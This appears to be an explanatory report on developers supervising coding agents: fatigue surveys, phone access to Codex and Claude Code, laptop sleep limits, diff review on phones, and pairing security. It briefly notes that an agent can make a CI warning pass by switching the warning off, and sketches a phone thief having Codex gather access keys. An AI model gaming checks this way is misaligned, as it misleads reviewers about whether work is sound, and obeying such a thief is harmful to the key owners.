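Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). BCG defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. Among AI users, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), and the figure was 18% in software development, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. These figures include anyone who reported experiencing it even once, and respondents judged for themselves whether AI was the cause.

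The findings on oversight are more relevant to people who run several agents. According to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*, workers whose jobs involved a lot of direct oversight of AI reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those with little. People with more agents to oversee may have harder jobs, and a survey taken at one moment can't rule that out. Respondents felt most productive with three AI tools and less productive with a fourth. This isn't a limit on sessions, since one tool can run six of them. BCG also found burnout scores 15% lower among people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks. The Decoder notes that BCG sells advice on AI projects.

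Agents can make work both lighter and more tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload and 72% that agents made coding more enjoyable. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and this much demanding supervision. An agent that saves three hours of typing but adds an hour of careful reading would produce this combination. Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was among the hardest activities, with 58% rating it very or extremely demanding. Developers who found it draining to monitor agents while doing something else were more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying, though the correlation was moderate. The respondents were volunteers, most of them eligible for a small payment, so the percentages may not hold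 for developers in general.

At JetBrains, which makes programming tools, including AI ones, 51% of technical staff who used agents said their cognitive load had fallen and 31% said it had risen, according to Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues' *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026). Their answers were almost unrelated to how many hours they thought they had saved. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired".

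*The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) measured mental load from electrical activity in the brain rather than from self-reports. Eleven students wore headsets while they programmed for 20 minutes with an agent and 20 minutes with a chat assistant that left most of the editing to them. The signals suggested a higher load with the agent, especially while students wrote prompts and checked the running program. The result is tentative because one of the four combinations of tool and project had usable recordings from only three people. The study also didn't test anyone supervising more than one agent.

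Two personal accounts suggest effects that such studies may miss. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, a comment on the Berkeley findings, Willison (2026) describes getting a lot done on two or three parallel projects and feeling mentally drained after an hour or two. Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said her team had begun to find the work lonely because everyone spent so much time with their agents. The company responded with hackathons and lunches where people program together, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*.

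### Does a phone shorten the day or spread it?

Agents let some people leave their desks. Alon Sabi, a developer LeadDev interviewed, now goes for walks and works out what to ask for next while he is out. He can do this without a phone if he is willing to let the agent wait.

In *The walking tour I half-attended*, Luther describes fixing a bug during a three-hour family tour of Istanbul. A tester reported the bug just before the tour, and it needed fixing within a day or two. Luther started a Claude Code session on a computer, connected to it from a phone and pasted in the tester's description during the tour. Luther then prompted, waited and gave feedback, with two or three rounds of code review. The corrected version was ready for retesting well before the tour ended.

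Luther was pleased not to have left the family for an hour to work at a laptop. But Luther also welcomed the distraction during the duller parts of the tour, and wondered whether this was just a productive version of doomscrolling, the habit of endlessly reading bad news on a phone. In the post, Luther doesn't mention reading the diff, so it is hard to tell whether the code was also checked less carefully.

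A phone can reduce the time spent working and still take up more of an evening. Suppose a job needs either 40 minutes at a laptop or twelve two-minute checks on a phone, spread evenly over three hours. Using the phone takes 16 fewer minutes, but leaves at most 12 minutes free between checks, compared with 140 uninterrupted minutes after working at the laptop.

No study has compared agent users with and without phone access, so any answer has to be inferred from older technology. Work email is the nearest precedent, and it doesn't suggest that being reachable shortens the working day. *'The lines between work and personal time have become increasingly blurred'* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that placed UK workers among the most "always-on" in the world, even when they were sick. This is weak evidence, because an international ranking can't separate the effect of phones from that of employers.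 Unlike a colleague, an agent can be left waiting until morning without causing offence, but it also replies at 11 p.m., when most colleagues would be asleep, and each reply can bring another question.

Checking agents from a phone probably shortens some jobs, like Luther's, but spreads the working day over more hours. The effect depends on whether it replaces time at a laptop or adds work that the developer wouldn't otherwise have done that evening. steipete built an app for reaching agents from a phone, then realised that its purpose was "better access to my drug".

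Ye recommends handling non-urgent results in batches and setting aside time for uninterrupted work. Some developers have set stricter limits. Avo, for example, now closes the laptop by 6 p.m. and reports making better decisions the next day. An agent can still run overnight under such a rule if its task is unlikely to need an answer before morning.

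## Why did OpenAI put Codex on phones, and did it free developers from their laptops?

OpenAI said it put Codex on phones because long tasks stall when nobody is around to answer a question or approve the next step. The phone let developers do both away from their desks. It did not keep the laptop running, so it helped most when the agent worked on a computer that developers could leave on when they went out. Developers who could give a task to OpenAI's cloud service could shut their laptops, and by November 2026 the iPhone app let them choose between that service and their own computers.

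### Connecting a phone to a Mac

According to OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026), the preview of 14 May was available on every ChatGPT plan, including the free one. At first a phone could connect only to a Mac running the Codex app. That Mac was the host, the computer that runs the harness and stores the files.

According to OpenAI's guide, *Remote connections*, the developer selects "Set up Codex mobile" on the Mac and uses the phone to scan the QR code that appears. ChatGPT opens on the phone, and the developer confirms that both devices use the same account and completes any extra sign-in step, such as a passkey. The Mac then appears in a list of hosts on the phone. Developers who normally used Codex from the command line or inside a code editor had to install the Mac app first, because setup could start only there.

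A laptop on a home or airport network usually can't accept connections from outside. OpenAI solves this with a relay, an online service that passes messages between the phone and the Mac without exposing the Mac to the public internet. OpenAI says little about how its relay works, but Anthropic describes its own arrangement for Claude Code in more detail. Claude Code's harness on the laptop makes only outgoing connections. It registers with Anthropic's servers and repeatedly checks them for work, and the servers pass on whatever the developer types on the phone.

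Suppose the developer with the faulty login message is waiting for a coffee and types the request into the phone. The relay carries it to the Mac, where Codex searches the site's files and sends prompts to the model as usual. When Codex needs permission to run the tests, the request appears on the phone. The developer approves it, the tests run on the Mac, and the phone shows the results and the two-line diff. The developer can also view screenshots and terminal output, start other threads, or switch to a different model.

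Codex uses the files, passwords and tools on the Mac. Some source code does leave the Mac, because the phone displays diffs, which consist of source code. The harness also sends the contents of files to the model on OpenAI's servers, with or without a phone. Vaughan (2026) therefore can't be right in *Codex Remote GA*, an article on an unofficial blog about Codex, that source code never leaves the host. The working copy of the project stays on the Mac, and commands run there.

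### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI wrote that agents were taking on longer work, and that people needed an easy way to answer questions, approve steps and change direction. It argued that a quick check-in could keep a thread moving and prevent rework.

One of its examples is a commute. Before leaving for the office, a developer asks Codex for a refactor, a reorganisation of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged. During the commute, Codex finds two reasonable approaches and needs someone to choose. Suppose the commute takes 45 minutes, Codex asks after ten, and the work takes another 30 minutes after the answer. If the developer can't answer until they reach the office, Codex waits 35 minutes. Answering by phone within two minutes would let Codex finish the refactor at least three minutes before they arrive.

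The example works only if the host runs throughout the commute, so it can't be a laptop shut in the developer's bag. It could be a Mac mini, a remote machine, or a laptop left open at home, but the developer would then need another computer at the office to review the result. OpenAI's guide also covers this arrangement, in which one computer running the Codex app controls another. The people in Business Insider's article, by contrast, carried their hosts with them.

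OpenAI's announcement does not mention half-open laptops or sleep. Semafor tentatively linked them to the launch. Business Insider's article appeared two days before the launch, too late to have prompted the feature. *Mastering Codex Remote for engineering* (Ricouard, 2026), a post on OpenAI's developer blog dated 23 June, describes additions made over the previous two months, so the work probably predates the news articles. OpenAI's engineers had known about sleeping laptops since at least February, but nothing in the announcement suggests that this was the reason for the phone app.

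OpenAI also had commercial reasons, though this is an inference. More than 4 million people were using Codex each week, and access from the ChatGPT app gave them more chances to use it. It also made Codex visible to people who had ChatGPT on their phones but had never tried a coding agent. OpenAI sells larger usage allowances on its more expensive plans, and an agent uses up its allowance faster when it spends less time waiting for the user.

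Competition probably mattered as well, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention rivals. Anthropic had a similar feature for Claude Code, called Remote Control, by February 2026, nearly three months before OpenAI's. *Your Computer Has to Stay On* (2026), gu-log's commentary on notes by Simon Willison, discussed it that month. GitHub also lets people follow and direct its command-line agent from another device through a link or a QR code. OpenAI's stated reason could also be true, since a feature that spares users some waiting is easier to sell.

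### What the laptop still had to do

Developers still had to keep their laptops running to use Codex from a phone. According to the launch-week instructions, if the Mac slept, lost its network connection or Codex was closed, remote access stopped until the Mac was available again. OpenAI told people to keep the computer plugged in and turn on the "Keep this Mac awake" setting.

By 26 May, OpenAI had added a rule that a plugged-in laptop could stay available with its lid open, but also needed an external display if the lid was closed. Choosing Sleep from the Mac's menu still ended remote access. The new setting therefore seems to prevent idle sleep but not the sleep triggered by closing the lid, the same limit as Apple's `caffeinate`.

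The result depended on where the laptop was:

| Where the Mac laptop is | Can the phone reach the agent? |
|---|---|
| Open on a desk and plugged in, with the keep-awake setting on | Yes |
| Shut on a desk and plugged in, with an external display | Yes |
| Shut on a desk and plugged in, with no display | No, because the Mac sleeps |
| Half-open in someone's arms, on battery | Only while it stays awake and online, and OpenAI advises plugging it in |
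| Shut in a bag | No, unless a separate tool blocks lid-close sleep |

Someone crossing an airport could read and answer an agent's approval requests on their phone without stopping to open the laptop fully, but they still had to carry the laptop half-open. They might also need the phone as a hotspot to keep the laptop online.

Using the phone with a keep-awake tool would have come closer to what developers wanted. With Adrafinil running, a developer could close the laptop, put it in a bag and answer the agent's questions from the phone. But Adrafinil blocks sleep only during a turn, so the developer couldn't send a new request after the turn ended.

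Developers still needed the Mac even when they moved their code to a rented server. Codex could work on the server over SSH, but OpenAI explained that the phone connected to the Codex app on the Mac, which then connected to the server. Although the server could run all night, the developer could reach it from the phone this way only while the Mac was awake.

This disappointed some people on launch day. One Hacker News user had hoped the phone app would connect to Codex's cloud service, which then worked on phones only through the browser. Another pointed out that the command `codex remote-control` ran on Linux without the desktop app. It looked unfinished, since the phone app treated a copy built from the latest source code as out of date.

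Some descriptions of the feature could lead readers to expect more. OpenAI promised in its launch post on X, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI is bringing Codex to the ChatGPT mobile apps* (2026), that Codex would "keep running on your laptop, Mac mini, or devbox". On a laptop, that was true only if the owner met the conditions in the guide. In June, Vaughan (2026) listed stopping when the lid closes among the limits that the remote feature "dissolves". That is true when the agent runs on another computer, but in that case closing the laptop wouldn't stop it anyway.

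Claude Code's Remote Control has the same limit because its sessions also run on the developer's own machine. Anthropic describes the phone and browser as a window into that session, so the computer has to stay on with Claude Code running. Claude Code reconnects by itself after the laptop wakes from sleep, and permission requests stay open until someone answers them.

In Remote Control's server mode, an awake laptop without a network can cause more trouble than a sleeping one. In this mode, one program waits for remote connections and can run several sessions. If the machine is awake but offline for roughly ten minutes, the program exits, and the developer has to restart it on the computer. A developer who carries a half-open laptop through a long stretch without Wi-Fi could therefore find that the phone has nothing to connect to, whereas a closed laptop would have reconnected when it woke.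 Ordinary interactive sessions don't have this problem, because they keep trying to reconnect for as long as the outage lasts.

### From May to November 2026

OpenAI changed the feature repeatedly over the next six months. Most of the dates below come from its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) cover the November change, and Vaughan's *Codex Thread Handoff* (2026) covers the transfer between computers.

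| Date | What changed | Could the laptop now sleep? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Codex could keep operating a Mac's apps after the screen locked | No, a locked Mac is still awake |
| 29 May | Windows computers could be hosts | No |
| June | A thread could move from one computer to another | Yes, if the other computer stayed awake |
| 25 June | The phone feature left preview, with stricter pairing | No |
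| 29 September | Codex Cloud could start and continue tasks from a phone | Yes |
| 18 November | The iPhone app offered Cloud or a paired computer for each new task | Yes, with Cloud |

The transfer in June, which OpenAI calls a handoff, came closest to solving the carriers' original problem. Suppose a developer has to leave for the airport while an agent is halfway through a task on a laptop, and has a desktop at home that never sleeps. Codex can move the thread to the desktop along with the code, the project's recorded history and any uncommitted changes, which a cloud session usually lacks. The developer can then shut the laptop and continue the conversation from the phone, through the desktop.

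Before a handoff, the developer must connect the desktop to Codex and set up a project there for the same repository. OpenAI also advises installing the credentials, plugins and tools that the agent will need on the desktop. Someone with only one computer can't use a handoff without renting a second.

Renting a server became easier on the day the phone feature left preview, when OpenAI released a plugin that lets Codex rent one from the hosting company DigitalOcean, set up SSH access and connect the server to the Codex app. This removes some of the work that put people off, but developers still have to pay for the server. They could also still need a Mac or Windows computer to reach it from a phone. As late as August, Happier's *Codex from your phone* described Linux machines as reachable only through one of those computers. Happier sells a rival product, so it has a reason to emphasize the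 limits, but it attributes each of them to OpenAI's documentation and admits that its own product can't work on a sleeping computer either.

The same page quotes OpenAI as ruling out handoffs to a Codex cloud environment. So in August, a developer at the gate with a half-finished task on their laptop couldn't move it to OpenAI's servers and close the lid. They would have had to start the task in the cloud.

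In late August, OpenAI still told people in *Working on your phone* to keep the paired computer awake, online and signed in to the same account as the phone.

The biggest change for people who wanted to shut their laptops came on 29 September. Codex Cloud lets someone start a task on a phone and continue it later on a computer, and OpenAI says tasks can keep running while the user's computer is asleep. Developers set up a reusable environment with the project's repositories, tools and dependencies, and each task gets its own isolated workspace. Cloud sessions already existed, but the reusable environments address one of their worst problems, which was getting a project's tests to run somewhere other than the developer's own machine.

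In November, the iPhone app added a choice to the screen where developers start a task, letting them pick either Cloud or a paired computer and project. They don't need the laptop for Cloud tasks, as long as the code is in a repository and the tests can run in the prepared environment. They still have to pick the laptop and leave it awake if the agent needs files that exist only there or a device plugged into it.

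OpenAI has not published how often people make each choice or how many Codex users work from a phone, so it is impossible to tell how many people the feature has allowed to close their laptops.

### A broken build in the boarding queue

*AI agents aha moment* (Pop, 2026) describes how Iustin Pop, a programmer, fixed a bug at an airport in September 2026 with his laptop shut. He didn't need to keep it half-open because the work took place on GitHub's servers.

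Pop had reached the gate early and worked for about an hour. Before boarding, Pop ran the tests, saved a last change, sent it to GitHub and closed the laptop. GitHub then ran continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests each change on a server. Pop got a phone notification that the build had failed, because CI used stricter settings than the laptop and treated a warning as an error.

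Pop had planned to fix the problem on the plane, but noticed a button for GitHub's Copilot agent in the phone app and pressed it out of curiosity. The agent read the error messages, wrote a fix and opened a pull request. It couldn't run the tests, because its environment had no network access and it couldn't install what the tests needed. Pop started a CI run on the fix and went to buy a bottle of water.

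The build failed again. Two test files had a similar problem, but the first build had stopped at the first error, so the agent had seen only one. Pop wrote a comment asking for another attempt, but nothing happened until Pop tagged Copilot by name. The agent finished the second fix while Pop was scanning the boarding pass and walking to the plane. Pop reran CI, it passed, and Pop merged the change.

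Two days later, Pop used the 20 minutes before a running race to have the agent write more tests for a simple part of the same project. All of this Copilot use cost $1.92.

Pop still had to press the button for the airport repair, start the tests twice, explain what was wrong with the first fix, work out why the agent hadn't replied, and merge the result. The laptop didn't need to be awake for any of this, because everything the agent needed was already on GitHub. If Pop had closed the lid without sending the last change there, the agent would have been working on older code.

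The job also suited an agent working away from its owner's computer. It was small, the error message was clear, and the agent hadn't written the CI checks itself. CI caught the incomplete first fix, but it might not have caught a bad one, since an agent can sometimes make a warning disappear by switching it off. Pop's post describes CI passing and then the merge, and doesn't mention reading the diff in between. The risk was small for a warning in two test files on a personal project, but a change to a payment system would need a closer review than most people can do while boarding a plane.

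### Reading a diff on a phone

Ricouard calls the phone a "control plane" for work running elsewhere, and concedes that it can't replace a large monitor for reading code in depth. But OpenAI claims that many reviews are waiting on only one or two decisions, which a developer can make anywhere.

After Codex finishes a turn, the app can list the files that changed. The developer can open each file's diff, wrap long lines, view the rest of the file for context, and comment on particular lines. Ricouard describes leaving two comments from the phone, having Codex address them in the same thread, and then reviewing the smaller diff.

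A phone works as well as a monitor for reviewing the two-line login repair. For a change across forty files, a developer on a phone has to scroll a long way between a function and the places that use it, and remember one while reading the other. No experiment seems to have compared how many bugs developers miss on phones and on monitors. The closest evidence is Olsen and Wood's maze study, in which people kept fewer robots going when they had to scroll. Reading code is a different task, but it is also harder when the reader can't see the relevant parts together.

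Commands are shorter than diffs, yet they can be harder to judge. For example, the command that empties the table of user accounts could be inside a script, so that the approval request shows only this:

```
run-tests --prepare reset-users.js
```

The line fits easily on a phone, but it doesn't show what the script does or which database the laptop is connected to. A developer at a desk might already have the script and the settings open. On the phone, they would have to leave the request to find them and then come back, so many would tap yes without checking.

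Ricouard suggests using a side chat, a separate conversation attached to the thread, to ask what to check before approving a command. This is quicker than looking through files, and the answer may well mention the database. But the developer is then relying on a model to explain a command that a model proposed, and the explanation could repeat the misunderstanding that produced the command. For an unfamiliar command or a sensitive project, Ricouard also suggests approving it only once, or refusing and asking for a less risky method, which is safer. Waiting for another method is a smaller problem than losing the customers' accounts through a wrong approval.

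An approval can apply once, for the rest of the chat, or more widely. Ricouard recommends the narrowest permission that lets the work continue. A chat-wide approval makes sense for a test command the developer knows well, because it saves them from approving the same request repeatedly on a small screen. It would be a mistake for the command above, because the script could change between runs without any change to the command.

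The phone is better suited to redirecting an agent. A message sent while Codex is working can either queue until the current turn ends or steer the agent during that turn. If Codex has started to rewrite the whole login page, the developer can steer it with one sentence telling it to change only the message on the page. The sentence takes a few seconds to type and may prevent an hour of unwanted work.

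Steering can also do harm. Ricouard keeps queueing as the default because accidentally redirecting an agent is usually worse than waiting. The risk seems greater on a phone, where someone may read only the last few lines of a long turn and correct a mistake the agent has already dealt with.

Some of the difficulty came from ordinary software bugs. In November, OpenAI fixed a bug in its iPhone app that could make the message box stop responding after someone opened a task from a completion notification. Another bug left follow-up messages stuck in the queue because an earlier turn still appeared to be running. Both occurred when the phone was supposed to be most useful, just as an agent had finished and was ready for its next instruction.

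### A phone that can give orders to a work computer

A paired phone can start a task on a computer that holds a company's code and passwords, and can also approve the commands the task requires. Approval requests therefore offer little protection against someone who has picked up the phone. A thief could ask Codex to collect the access keys on the computer and then approve the command. The project's other restrictions would still apply, including sandboxing (limits on what the agent's commands can reach), which OpenAI confirms covers remote sessions. How much they would help depends on how strictly the developer had set them.

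According to Ricouard, users can require Face ID or the phone's passcode to open Codex as a first defence, so a thief who grabs an unlocked phone still can't get into the app. In a managed workspace, an administrator may also have to allow remote control before anyone can connect, so companies can keep it off.

From 25 June, OpenAI required a separate QR pairing for each combination of phone and computer, so someone with two phones and three computers would need six. Because pairing starts on the computer, someone with only a stolen account password should not be able to add a phone remotely. Existing connections used since 8 June stayed paired, so owners had a reason to check the list of connected devices in the app's settings. Signing out turns off remote control but leaves the pairings in place.

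Anthropic offers a check for Claude Code called Trusted Devices, which is off by default and was still in beta in November. When it is on, a phone must enrol shortly after a full sign-in. If the last sign-in is more than 18 hours old, the user has to confirm their presence with a face scan, a fingerprint or a passkey before viewing or directing a session. Someone who loses a phone can remove it from their account settings, which revokes its access immediately. When a company turns the check on, sessions already running continue without it until they end.

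While Remote Control is connected, Anthropic stores the session's transcript on its servers to keep the developer's devices in sync. The transcript includes the agent's tool activity, which can contain parts of files and command output. Organisations that have arranged for Anthropic to retain none of their data can't use Remote Control.

The computer left behind may need as much protection as the phone. Since 21 May, eligible Mac users have been able to let Codex keep operating the Mac's apps after the screen locks. Windows support arrived a week later. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026) explains that Codex moved the pointer and typed on the active desktop there, and that the computer had to stay unlocked for such tasks to continue while its owner was away. Ordinary coding tasks don't involve controlling the desktop. But a developer who left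 one of these tasks running in a shared office and went out with only a phone left behind an unlocked work computer that anyone walking past could use.
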